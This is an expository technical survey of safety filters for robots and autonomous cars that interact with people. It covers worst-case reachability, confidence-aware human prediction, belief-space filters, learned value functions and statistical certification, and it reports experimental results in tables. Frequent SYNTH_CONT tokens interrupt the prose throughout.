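A filter that treats the partner as an adversary prepares the robot for the worst reaction the partner could choose after seeing the robot's action, so no reaction can leave the robot worse off than that. This covers a driver who brakes politely at 2 m/s² in response to the robot, a driver who speeds up to block it, and a stubborn driver who does neither. The filter therefore avoids both kinds of overconfidence.

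But a model of influence can still help the robot make progress, by ruling out some of those responses.

### Why better forecasts don't unfreeze a robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a dense crowd stops because every path looks unsafe. Many researchers had blamed uncertainty, because forecasts of each pedestrian's position spread out over time until they cover the whole floor. The obvious remedy was to forecast each person more precisely.

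Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives a proof that this can't be enough. Let f_R be the robot's path, f the paths of everyone else and c(f_R, f) a cost that grows with the length of the robot's path and with collisions. The robot picks the f_R with the lowest expected cost:

J(f_R) = average of c(f_R, f) over the forecast of f.

With perfect forecasts, the people's paths f are known, and J(f_R) for a robot path f_R is just c(f_R, f). Each extra person takes up more of the floor, so the robot's best remaining path gets worse until no path is left. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading the people's predicted positions over more of the floor.

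In an invented example, four people, each 0.5 m wide, walk side by side down a corridor 4 m wide, with gaps of 0.4 m between them and at each wall. A robot 0.6 m wide coming the other way can't get through, even though it knows exactly where everyone will walk. If the two people in the middle each moved 10 cm away from each other, the robot would just fit.

The forecast in this argument is "perfect" only for people who take no notice of the robot. Trautman's solution was to forecast the robot and the people together. The planner samples possible paths for everyone and multiplies the weight of each combination by

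1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

for each pair of agents at each moment, where d is the distance between them and h sets how much space they keep. With α = 0.99, two paths that coincide keep 1% of their weight, paths a distance h apart keep 40%, and paths 3h apart keep nearly all of it. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination.

### The crowd data

Trautman first tested the planner on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, both this planner and a noncooperative one, which forecast each person's movement separately, got the same start and destination as a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The averages below are in pixels and come from the ten individual results. Trautman counted anything over 13 pixels, roughly a person's shoulder width, as a safe distance.

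| | Average path length | Average closest approach | Runs with an approach of 13 pixels or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian | 378 | 21 | 4 |
| Cooperative planner | 370 | 23 | 1 |
| Noncooperative planner | 403 | 28 | 3 |

The noncooperative planner mostly took detours, and its paths were about 9% longer than the cooperative planner's. It stayed farther from people on average, but its minimum distance, 8 pixels, was the smallest in the test. The people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian whom the planner replaced. The test therefore shows that the cooperative planner could anticipate a gap that opened for a human, but it doesn't show that a crowd would make room for a robot.

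Trautman tested a robot in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 runs across all the methods. The robot's top speed was 0.3 m/s. Trautman walked nearby and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. Trautman stopped the robot in 80 of 126 runs with the noncooperative planner (63%) and 21 of 108 with the cooperative one (19%).

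Part of that difference arose because the noncooperative planner had more of its runs at busy times. Judging by its results at each density, the cooperative planner's rate would have been about 32% with the same mix of crowd densities, still half the noncooperative planner's rate. In the densest crowds, above about 0.8 people per square metre, nearly every run with either planner ended in an emergency stop.

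Ignoring influence made this robot less safe as well as slower. According to Trautman, the noncooperative planner found no path through the crowd and moved the robot slowly along the walls, which the robot couldn't do precisely enough. The counts don't show that the robot would have hit twice as many people, because they measure emergency stops, including stops for walls, and the person deciding when to stop knew which planner was running.

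The cooperative planner chooses the most probable paths for everyone, a form of joint planning that can leave a robot relying on people who don't yield. Trautman argues that the robot will notice an uncooperative person as it gets closer and go round them. It has time to do so because it moves at 0.3 m/s and can brake almost instantly, an advantage a car wouldn't have.

### Two reasons for freezing

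A robot with a worst-case filter can freeze in front of a single person in a wide corridor, because the person could step sideways at any moment and the robot might not get clear in time. If the robot can safely rule out sudden sidesteps, it can use a narrower control bound and pass.

With four people abreast, narrowing the bound doesn't help, because the gaps are still 0.4 m wide even if the robot assumes each person will stay exactly on their current path. The robot needs a forecast in which people move in response to it, or it has to wait until they have passed. Tian and colleagues describe the same difficulty in traffic. A filter that narrows its bound with a forecast that ignores the robot will still block a merge, because the forecast doesn't predict that the other driver will make space.

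A robot can also get stuck if its planner keeps driving it towards the goal and its filter keeps pulling it back at the boundary of the unsafe set. The robot may then stop or go back and forth. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, warn of this and give the planner the unsafe set in advance, so that it discards paths through the set during the search. This removes the conflict, but the unsafe set stays the same size.

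Another drawback is that others might take advantage of a robot that always backs off. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) proves that this need not happen in a competitive game if both players have perfect safety filters. If neither player can gain by changing strategy while the filters are on, neither can gain by switching to any other safe strategy without them. But a human driver may take risks that such a filter would forbid, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

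### How a worst-case controller can still collide

Under Pandya and colleagues' worst-case controller, the robot arm still collided in 1.4% of trials, and each condition the guarantee depends on can fail in practice.

The robot may start inside the unsafe set. If someone steps out of a side room 2 m in front of the corridor robot when it is 3 m from its doorway, the robot is already in that set and no filter can guarantee safety, although the person will probably just wait.

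The model of the sensors or the movement may be wrong. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot always knows both agents' states accurately. Suppose the corridor robot is moving forward when it reaches the boundary, 3 m out with a gap of 6.5 m, but reacts 0.3 s late. If the person is running at 3 m/s, the robot is then 3.3 m out with a gap of 5.3 m, which is 1.8 m short of the 7.1 m it needs there.

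The value function may be only an approximation. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) computed an exact solution for two aircraft on a grid with 81 points along each of three dimensions, or about 530,000 points. With six dimensions, the same spacing would need about 280 billion. For larger problems, researchers therefore train a neural network to satisfy the equation that defines the value function as nearly as possible. DeepReach, a widely used method, penalises errors equally in both directions, so it can label unsafe states as safe. ConDR adjusts the equation by a safety margin ε to push the network's errors towards caution. If the network solved the adjusted equation exactly, it would label every unsafe state as unsafe.

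Both were tested as filters on an aircraft that flew straight ahead unless the filter took over, while another aircraft tried to hit it. Every run began from a state that was safe according to the exact solution, so an exact filter would have prevented every collision.

| Description of the two aircraft | Opponent | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position and heading (3 numbers) | Always turns towards its target | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
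| Same | Learned worst case | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Separate positions and headings (6 numbers) | Always turns towards its target | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Same | Learned worst case | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

When the state was described with three numbers, DeepReach labelled only about 0.2% of unsafe states as safe, but 4.6% of runs against the simpler opponent ended in a collision. Its few errors probably lie near the boundary, where the filter has to act. The three-number and six-number descriptions cover the same physical situation, but ConDR collided more often when it used six numbers, which suggests that the harder approximation caused the extra collisions.

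More caution doesn't necessarily prevent collisions. One experimental variant of ConDR labelled every state unsafe, so the filter was always in control. The aircraft collided in 35% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter. The filter takes its evasive action from the slope of the value function, and a function that is wrong everywhere can steer the aircraft the wrong way.

The margin ε also protects against errors in the model of how the aircraft move. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the filter assumed. The collision rate stayed about the same until the error was roughly as large as ε, so a margin of 0.02 allowed for an error of about 2% in each speed. Larger margins tolerated larger errors but made the learned unsafe set less accurate.

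Finally, the calculation may leave somebody out. The corridor robot's escape route works against one person, but not if a second person is coming through the doorway behind the robot. Two filters that are each correct for one partner can require opposite actions. Trautman's cafeteria planners accounted for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, because they had to produce a new plan about ten times a second.

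The value function is harder to learn when it includes every agent. Givens and colleagues also simulated three cars that were all trying to avoid each other, a system that takes nine numbers to describe. From starting states not verified as safe, the cars collided in 15.5% of runs with no filter, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. Some of those starting states may have made a collision unavoidable. But none of the cars was an adversary, so these failures occurred in an easier problem than the one a worst-case filter is meant to handle.

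### Checking a learned filter

Several recent papers try to restore some of the safety guarantee lost by using a network. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) sets out conditions that would prove a trained network safe, checks whether the network meets them, and uses any counterexamples to train it further. Because a network's safety value may not match the safety its policy achieves, Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, uses *conformal prediction* to calibrate when the filter should take over. Conformal prediction turns a model's errors on test cases into a probabilistic bound.

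Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use random tests to find regions where a learned controller can be trusted. To show with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is at most ε (here a probability), they need about

N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

samples. They chose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which gives 158. This certifies only that at most one in ten starting states drawn in the same way would fail. A limit of one in a million would take nearly 16 million samples, and their drone had to run some of these tests during flight.

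In Smith and colleagues' simulated drone race, the drone switches to a conventional planner whenever it is outside the certified regions, where they say they can't guarantee safety. That planner was active in 38% of time steps. The certificate applies to the states used for testing, which may differ from those the drone meets in a race. The opponent in the tests always flew aggressively towards the gate under a fixed control rule, so the certificate doesn't cover every move an opponent could make.

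*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) extends the adversarial game to systems whose physics and disturbances are hard to specify. A robot policy and an opponent train against each other inside a learned world model. The robot can prepare only for dangers that the world model can represent, and models trained on ordinary driving often fail to represent a crash.

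## How can a robot notice that its partner is not responding as expected?

A robot can guard against just a few of its partner's possible actions while the partner behaves as predicted, and against more when the partner stops doing so. This requires measuring, during the encounter, how well the prediction fits the partner's behavior. Tian and colleagues built a safety filter for cars that does this. They also tested it with parts removed, which helps to separate the effects of the two kinds of overconfidence.

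### Leaders and followers

The filter predicts the human driver with a leader-follower game like the one in Sadigh's planner, except that either driver may lead. A human who follows takes the robot's plan u_R as given and compares options against it. A human who leads expects the robot to adapt, and so compares options against the robot's best reply to each, u_R*(u_H):

follower: P(u_H) is proportional to e^(β · R_H(x, u_R, u_H))

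leader: P(u_H) is proportional to e^(β · R_H(x, u_R*(u_H), u_H))

R_H is the human's reward over the next two seconds. It covers speed, comfort, keeping to the lane, progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving.

β is usually called *rationality*. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. When β is large, the human almost always picks the best one. Tian and colleagues use β values of 0.1, 1 and 20. If braking is worth one unit more than holding speed, these values make braking 1.1, 2.7 and nearly 500 million times as likely as holding speed.

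Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed treating β as a measure of how well the robot's model predicts a person's behavior, instead of how rational the person is. Suppose someone sensibly walks around spilled coffee, but the robot doesn't know about the spill and expects a straight line to the door. Its model can explain the detour only as randomness, so the resulting low β means the model is missing something.

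A simulated drone flew around replays of 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When people walked around a spill, a drone that kept re-estimating β almost always stayed a safe distance away. It kept farther away than drones with β fixed high or low, and it reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal the drone didn't know about, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that re-estimated β was several seconds faster. The method assumes that people do not react to the drone, and the recorded walkers could not have reacted to it.

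### From a belief to a control bound

Tian and colleagues combine this confidence measure with the game. Their filter keeps a joint belief over the human's role λ (leader or follower) and β. It compares the last two seconds of driving with each combination:

new b(λ, β) is proportional to P(observed driving | λ, β) × old b(λ, β)

It then averages the forecasts of all combinations, weighted by this belief, and drops every path with a probability of 0.001 or less. The strongest braking, acceleration and steering in any remaining path become the control bound. Finally, it looks up the precomputed unsafe set for that bound.

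If neither role explains how the car is driving, the belief shifts to low values of β and the forecast spreads probability more evenly across the possible paths. Few paths are then unlikely enough to rule out, so the bound widens towards everything the car can physically do.

In an invented example, a robot enters a roundabout in front of a driver who can brake, hold speed or accelerate. For a follower, braking is worth 1, holding speed 0 and accelerating −1. For a leader, holding speed is worth 1 and the other actions 0. For simplicity, β is either 20 or 0.1, and the filter ignores actions with a probability below 3%. It initially assigns a 97% probability to the driver being a follower with β = 20 and 1% to each of the other three combinations. The driver then holds speed.

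| Observations of the driver holding speed | Follower, β = 20 | Leader, β = 20 | Either role, β = 0.1 | Actions the filter guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1% | 2% | braking |
| 1 | 0% | 59% | 41% | all three |
| 2 | 0% | 81% | 19% | all three |
| 3 | 0% | 92% | 8% | holding speed |

One observation is enough to rule out that the driver is an obliging follower. The filter can't yet distinguish a leader from a driver its model doesn't fit, so the robot guards against anything the driver might do. After two more observations, the filter assigns a fairly high probability to the driver being a leader, and the bound on the driver's actions narrows again. The new bound excludes gentle braking, so the robot is unprepared if the driver finally notices it and slows down.

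Some filters of this kind do not return to the full worst case. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), the designer chooses the lower value of β based on how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against when confidence is low.

### Removing one part at a time

Tian and colleagues simulated a car merging into a roundabout and another changing lanes on a highway. The car's planner always assumed that the human would follow, so the filter sometimes had to correct it. Some simulated drivers played the game well and some played it loosely. Others kept their controls constant, like a distracted driver, and so did not respond to the car. The table gives the override rate, which is the share of time the filter was in control, averaged over 20 interactions per condition.

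| Scenario | Driver | Worst-case filter | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | plays the game | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | plays it loosely | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | does not respond | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway | plays the game | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway | plays it loosely | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway | does not respond | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions in any condition. The adaptive filter intervened much less than the worst-case filter with drivers who fitted its model, and almost as often with drivers who did not. Tian and colleagues define the rate as a number of time steps, but they describe the fall from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20%, which makes sense only if the figures are percentages of the time. The relative fall is 80%.

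After the confidence check was removed, the filter could classify the driver as leading or following but could not detect that neither description fitted. In the roundabout, 25% of interactions with the unresponsive driver ended in a collision. The override rate was only 11.3 because the control bound did not include the driver's actual behaviour, so the filter detected little need to intervene.

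Another version kept the confidence check but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot. When tested with the driver who plays the game, this filter had no collisions, but its override rate was 24.7, about the same as the worst-case filter's. A driver who makes room appears irrational under a model that predicts no reaction, so the filter's confidence stayed low and it guarded against nearly everything.

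These results fit the broader pattern that counting on a response leads to collisions and ignoring influence slows the robot down. But they don't show that ignoring influence is safe, because the filter without a model of influence still had a confidence check, which detected that its forecast was wrong. Tian and colleagues did not report results for a filter with neither the model nor the check, which would most closely match a robot that trusts a fixed forecast.

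The samples are also small. If there were 20 interactions in these tests too, 25% is 5 collisions, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. With no collisions in 20, the true rate could still be up to 17%. The difference between 5 and 0 is barely large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance.

The unresponsive driver was also fairly easy to detect, because it behaved the same way from the start. A driver who seems to cooperate and then stops cooperating would be harder to detect.

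Recordings of 200 real traffic interactions between pairs of cars provide some evidence about the adaptive filter's caution, but not about collisions. The filter's unsafe sets were much smaller than the worst-case ones, but human drivers still entered some of the states it marked as unsafe, even when the filter was given the exact range of actions the other driver was about to use.

A driver may also fail to respond as expected because of a mistaken belief about the robot, which Google thought was true of the bus driver. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) simulated two cars changing lanes with wrong beliefs about each other's goals, and some of the interactions were unsafe or ended in deadlock. A model that estimates only each driver's own goals can't represent these mistaken beliefs. Tian and colleagues' filter could still detect that its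 predictions were failing, but it couldn't identify the reason.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose a robot is driving at 18 m/s and believes, at odds of 9 to 1, that its partner will yield. The partner is not going to. Every 0.1 s the robot makes an observation that is three times likelier if the partner won't yield than if it will. Each observation divides the odds by three:

9 to 1 → 3 to 1 → 1 to 1 → 1 to 3

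After 0.3 s, the robot has travelled 5.4 m and estimates a 75% probability that its partner won't yield. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 23.1 m. The table shows the results for higher and lower starting estimates if the robot brakes once its estimate reaches 75%.

| Starting odds that the partner will yield | Time to notice | Distance travelled meanwhile | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
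| 1 to 1 | 0.1 s | 1.8 m | 24.9 m |
| 9 to 1 | 0.3 s | 5.4 m | 28.5 m |
| 99 to 1 | 0.6 s | 10.8 m | 33.9 m |
| 999 to 1 | 0.8 s | 14.4 m | 37.5 m |

Suppose the partner's path is 30 m ahead when the robot first gets evidence that its partner is not responding as expected. A robot that started with odds of 9 to 1 that its partner would respond as expected stops 1.5 m short of the path, while one that started with odds of 99 to 1 reaches it at 7.4 m/s. Both robots detect their mistake, but detection helps only if the robot can still avoid a collision at that point.

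The robot can brake before it is 75% sure that its partner won't yield. If it braked as soon as the chance of not yielding passed 20%, the robot that started at 99 to 1 would brake after 0.3 s and stop in time. However, it would also brake unnecessarily more often for partners who were about to yield.

The example assumes stronger evidence than a robot would get in practice. A partner who means to yield may take a second to start braking, and until then looks the same as one who doesn't mean to yield. Observations 0.1 s apart also tend to share the same errors, so three of them provide less evidence than three independent ones.

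The robot can take even longer to notice a change if its partner has behaved as expected for a long time. Starting from even odds, ten observations that each favour yielding by three to one raise the odds of yielding to 59,049 to 1. If the partner then changes its mind, the robot needs another full second of contrary evidence to return to even odds, and it travels 18 m in that time. Drivers change roles during an encounter, and *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) models a driver who switches between leading and following. Fisac and colleagues limit the delay by moving the robot's belief slightly back towards even odds between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. If the belief in yielding could never exceed 95%, or 19 to 1, three contrary observations would make not yielding more likely.

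### Calculating the delay in advance

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute these delays before the robot is used. The method treats the robot's belief as a state that changes, like a position, and the human's actions as the controls that change it. The backward calculation used to find unsafe states can then find the longest and shortest times the robot could need to become, say, 90% sure of something.

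A contingent plan has to keep every branch open until the robot knows which to take, so the longest time the robot could need to learn this matters. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a robot car turning left while an oncoming car either went straight or turned. One planner guarded against both possibilities throughout, another committed to a branch after 0.33 s, and a third committed after the longest learning time. A negative gap between the cars means that they overlapped.

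| Planner | Starting belief | Average closest gap | Average distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | – | 0.73 m | 6.9 m |
| Commits after 0.33 s | correct | 0.19 m | 5.1 m |
| | wrong | −1.55 m | 5.1 m |
| | even | −0.76 m | 6.1 m |
| Commits after the longest learning time | correct | 0.58 m | 2.3 m |
| | wrong | 0.54 m | 5.3 m |
| | even | 0.55 m | 3.4 m |

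Committing early worked only if the robot's first guess was right. When the robot waited for the longest learning time, the average gap stayed positive whatever it believed at first, and the robot still got closer to its goal than when it guarded against both possibilities. The gap varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.8 m, so a positive average doesn't rule out a collision in some runs.

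The "longest" time also depends on an assumption about the driver, who could hide their real goal for longer if free to do anything. Bajcsy and colleagues gave the driver three possible steering actions and, at each moment, excluded any that someone with that goal would choose with a probability below 27%. This ensured that the driver eventually completed the manoeuvre.

However well a robot plans, it needs some minimum time to notice that its model of a person is wrong. In a simulated bookstore, a robot expected a pedestrian to walk to the door. If the pedestrian did something else, the robot needed at least 0.9 to 2.7 s to go from 50% to 90% sure that its model was wrong. It could learn fastest in the open space near the door, where a person can walk away from the door. In a cramped corner, every available step was consistent with heading for the door. The researchers recommend that robots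 be more careful around people in such places.

Faster computers remove only part of the delay. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, used a graphics processor to update this kind of forecast about 125 times a second for one person. Their camera tracked people only 30 times a second, so the robot had no new evidence for the extra updates.

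Lu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot moving at up to 1.1 m/s among as many as five people. At first the robot was too cautious because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. They fixed this by assuming that people standing still would not suddenly move fast, which narrowed the range of human actions the robot allowed for. They report some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and poor model fit. They also noticed that people often adjusted to the robot, which the model does not account for.

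Engineers are extending the same idea to robots that plan with learned world models. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. The paper points out that a monitor that only detects danger doesn't determine how the robot should intervene safely.

### Planning for a change of mind

A filter that updates its belief can still wrongly assume that its current control bound will last for the whole calculation. Tian and colleagues' design makes this assumption at each moment when it calculates the unsafe set. It widens the bound when the belief changes, but it doesn't check beforehand that the robot will be able to cope with the wider bound.

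Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, address this by including the belief in the reachability calculation. This is the belief-based filter that Hu later certified. With b for the belief and x⁺ and b⁺ for the next state and belief, the equation becomes

V(x, b) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H in Û(x, b) of V(x⁺, b⁺) } }.

The control bound Û(x, b), the set of human actions the robot guards against, depends on the robot's belief b about its partner's type. It contains only the actions of partner types whose probability is above a threshold. The human's action moves the human and also changes the robot's belief, which changes what the robot guards against next.

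Suppose a car assigns an 85% probability to the person crossing ahead being on a Segway. The model assumes that a rider can cross in only one direction, while a pedestrian can turn back. The car ignores possibilities below 20%, so it plans to pass behind the person. The person then slows to 1 m/s, which is possible for both but more likely for a pedestrian. The probability of a pedestrian rises above 20%, so the car must now allow for the person stepping back into its path. A filter that ignored the possibility of this change in belief could already have let the car get too close. The belief-space filter lets the car approach only if it could still avoid a pedestrian after the belief changed.

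Anticipating future evidence can also make the robot less cautious. If the person's next movements are certain to reveal their type in time, the car doesn't need to guard against both types for the whole crossing.

The filter guarantees safety if the calculation is exact and the person never takes an action that only a dropped type could take. Hu and colleagues call this condition the *inference hypothesis*. They tested what happens when the condition does not hold in a simplified version of the crossing, where they could solve the equation accurately. Each result below comes from 1,000 trials, and a failure is a collision or leaving the road.

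| What the filter guards against | Failures when the condition holds | Failures when it doesn't | Average time when it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Types now above the threshold | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| The same, allowing for changes in belief | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| Every type (worst case) | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

The middle two rows show the benefit of planning for changes in belief. Both filters drop the types that are currently unlikely, but only the belief-space filter prepares for a dropped type to become likely again. It was safer and faster than the other filter, but when the person broke the condition, the belief-space filter lost nearly all of its safety advantage.

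Hu and colleagues trained a neural network for the full version of the crossing because its 18 dimensions were too many to solve exactly. Against an opponent free to break the condition, the learned belief-space filter failed in 36.4% of trials and the learned worst-case filter failed in 8.1%. With a simulated person who was just walking somewhere, a little erratically, the belief-space filter failed in 0.5% of trials and the worst-case filter in 5.2%, but the car using the worst-case filter either failed or ran out of time in more than half the trials. Which filter is better therefore depends on how often real people do things that the robot has ruled out.

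The calculation also lets the robot learn about its opponent by influencing how it moves. In one trial, the opponent alternated between pedestrian-like and rider-like movements to hide its type. The car turned left, and the opponent moved to block it in a direction that only a pedestrian could go. This revealed that the opponent was a pedestrian and couldn't rush the other way as fast as a rider, so the car turned right and passed in front.

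In another trial, the car started out wrongly believing there was a 92% chance that the person would not cross. It gave each alternative 1%, below a 5% threshold. The person crossed and then abruptly turned back. A car that trusted the most likely forecast revised its belief too late and collided. The belief-space car got through, and the worst-case car stopped and never passed. This trial shows that a delay in detection can cause a crash, but one trial can't show how often that happens.

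Hu and colleagues also applied the method to a prediction network trained on recorded traffic. An opponent learned to make small movements that sharply changed the network's forecast. A planner that only replanned with each new forecast failed in every test against this opponent. It crossed without trouble when the other car replayed a recorded path, so frequent replanning may be adequate until somebody exploits the forecast.

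### Certifying the filter where its beliefs are reliable

A neural network doesn't inherit the guarantee of the equation it approximates, so Hu tests the finished filter statistically. Suppose k of N simulated trials fail. The certificate uses the smallest failure rate p for which

Σ C(N, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(N − i) ≤ 0.00001, summed from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were p. If that chance is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than p.

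The trials described earlier had 438 failures in 20,000, which certifies a safe rate of 97.34%. Using a much larger safety margin, so that the filter intervenes sooner everywhere, raised the certified rate to 98.7%, but the car then had to refuse many situations it could have handled.

Most failures followed a wrong belief about the person, so Hu restricted the filter to situations where its beliefs were likely to be right. Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict whether the person's actions would stay inside the inferred control bound throughout. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states. Of 20,000 new trials from the remaining states, 107 failed, and the certified safe rate rose to 99.21%. For the same certified rate, this method rejected far fewer starting states than a larger safety margin did.

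Hu's certificate guarantees, with 99.999% confidence, that at most 0.79% of encounters starting in the trusted region end in failure within 10 s. It covers only encounters with the same hostile opponent as before, sampled in the same way as the test trials.

The classifier also misses many wrong beliefs. The robot's belief was wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures. The basic procedure consults the classifier only once, at the start of the encounter. If the classifier rejects the situation, the car can hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter, but either option needs enough time and distance to avoid a collision.

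The certificate also depends on encounters staying the same when the robot's behaviour changes, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) explains why that is hard to ensure. Engineers measure how far people stray from their predicted movements and set the robot's safety margin based on the results. The new margin changes how the robot moves, which changes how people react, so the measurements no longer apply.

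One remedy is to measure again with the new margin and repeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people swerve more when a robot comes closer, so they stray from their forecasts by 1.8 − 0.5r metres when the robot keeps a margin of r metres. If engineers start with a margin of 1 m and use each measurement as the next margin, they measure 1.3 m, then 1.15 m, then 1.23 m, and the margin settles at 1.2 m. If people reacted three times as strongly, straying by 3 − 1.5r metres, the measurements would go from 1.5 m to 0.75 m to 1.88 m and never settle. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives conditions under which this kind of repeated correction converges.

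## How can a controller use its influence and keep a way out?

In the road-crossing simulation that Hu and colleagues used, the car narrows its control bound as it learns what type of partner it has met. But the actions it considers possible for each type don't depend on what the car is about to do. Pandya and colleagues extended that design so that the bound also depends on the robot's plan. Their controller, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), lets a robot arm reach for an object when it predicts that the human will probably pick another. The arm is supposed to do this only while it could still avoid a collision if the human did something else that the forecast rates as reasonably likely.

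### From a forecast to a control bound

During training, SLIDE rebuilds the control bound at every time step:

1. A simple planner that heads for the nearest object supplies the robot's plan.
2. The neural network described earlier uses this plan to forecast the human's actions over the next second. The forecast has several *modes*, such as carrying on to the same mug or turning to a bottle, with a probability for each.
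3. Within each mode, SLIDE keeps the action sequences that are likely enough (above a threshold δ) and finds the lowest and highest action anywhere in them.
4. SLIDE drops every mode with a probability below a second threshold, ε, and combines the ranges of the rest.

In symbols,

U_H(plan) = union of [lowest likely action, highest likely action] over all modes with probability ≥ ε.

In an invented example, a human arm has one joint and can apply a torque from −10 to 10. The human is approaching a bottle that the robot also plans to reach for.

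| What the human might do | Probability | Likely torques |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to a mug | 88% | −7 to −2 |
| Carry on to the bottle | 9% | 1 to 5 |
| Turn to the other bottle | 3% | 6 to 9 |

With ε at 5%, the bound includes a human who carries on, so the robot may reach for the bottle only if it could still get clear of that human. With ε at 10%, the bound includes only the human who turns away, so the robot relies on the human giving way, as the overconfident planners described earlier do.

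Step 3 makes the bound somewhat looser than the forecast. If the human is forecast to apply −2 now and −7 most of a second later, the bound allows −7 immediately.

### Training against a restricted adversary

SLIDE uses Hu and colleagues' belief-space version of the reach-avoid equation, with its value function V, but takes the adversary's actions from U_H(plan). The state has 39 numbers, 24 for the physical situation and 15 for the forecast, which is far too many for a grid, so Pandya and colleagues approximated the solution with reinforcement learning. One network is trained to choose robot torques that lower V, another to choose human torques that raise it, and a third to estimate V. If the adversary chooses a torque outside the bound, the simulator moves it back inside. Training took 61 hours on one graphics card, compared with 28 hours for a version with a marginal forecast and 5 hours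 for a worst-case version with no forecast.

In use, the robot's network receives the current state and forecast and outputs torques. The adversary is no longer present, and the real partner can exceed the bound. The controller has no separate check for this.

### Two arms and four objects

Each arm has two joints and moves in a plane, and the robot's arm is stronger. There are two mugs and two bottles on the table. The robot finishes when it reaches any of the four objects, so it can give way by choosing a different one.

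The simulated human watches the robot and estimates which object it is heading for. If the most likely object has a probability above 0.3 and is the same type as the human's own target, the human switches to the object the robot seems least likely to be heading for. This human is easy to influence because, with no information, it would already give each object a probability of 0.25. A single robot movement that is 1.3 times as likely for one object as for each of the others would then raise that object's probability above 0.3.

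Pandya and colleagues generated the training data by giving both arms random starting targets, which avoids the problem of hidden cues in traffic recordings. A random target can't be a sign of what the human was already going to do, so the conditional and interventional predictions should roughly agree. Recordings of people working together would not have this advantage.

### The results

Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each controller. The time-out column below is what remains after collisions and completed tasks.

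| Controller | Collided | Reached an object | Ran out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 28.5% | 71.5% | 0% | 3.5 s |
| Safe Set Algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 28.6% | 8.9 s |
| Worst case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 2.6 s |
| Marginal forecast | 1.5% | 98.0% | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9 s |

The last three controllers are the fairest comparison because all of them learned to play a reach-avoid game and differ mainly in what they assume about the human. The two that ignore influence were about as safe as SLIDE. They had 14 and 15 collisions (1.4% and 1.5%) to SLIDE's 19 (1.9%), and differences that small could easily be chance. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.3% for the worst-case controller and from 1.1% to 3% for SLIDE. If the measured rates were exactly right, showing reliably that SLIDE was less safe than the worst-case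 controller would take about 10,000 trials of each.

SLIDE's advantage is speed. It took 0.6 s (24%) less than the controller with the marginal forecast, and the sampling uncertainty in that difference is about 0.1 s. The marginal forecast saved almost no time compared with the worst-case assumption, although it shrank the human's control bound by more than a third in each dimension.

The robot with no safety layer was slower than all three because it uses a conventional tracking controller, while the other three learned to reach objects quickly during training. Some of their speed therefore doesn't come from how they model the human.

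In one example, Pandya and colleagues started the three learned controllers from the same position. SLIDE moved toward the blue bottle, which was also the human's target, and after 1.2 s the human switched to the yellow mug. The controller with the marginal forecast chose the nearest object, the yellow mug, and had to wait for the human to move away. The worst-case controller at first kept its arm away from all four objects, and it finished last.

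### Where the smaller bound comes from

The average bounds given earlier can show when SLIDE gains its freedom to move. Multiplying the ranges for the two control inputs gives the rough size of the whole bound. Here that size is given as a share of the 20 × 20 units that a worst-case controller must cover.

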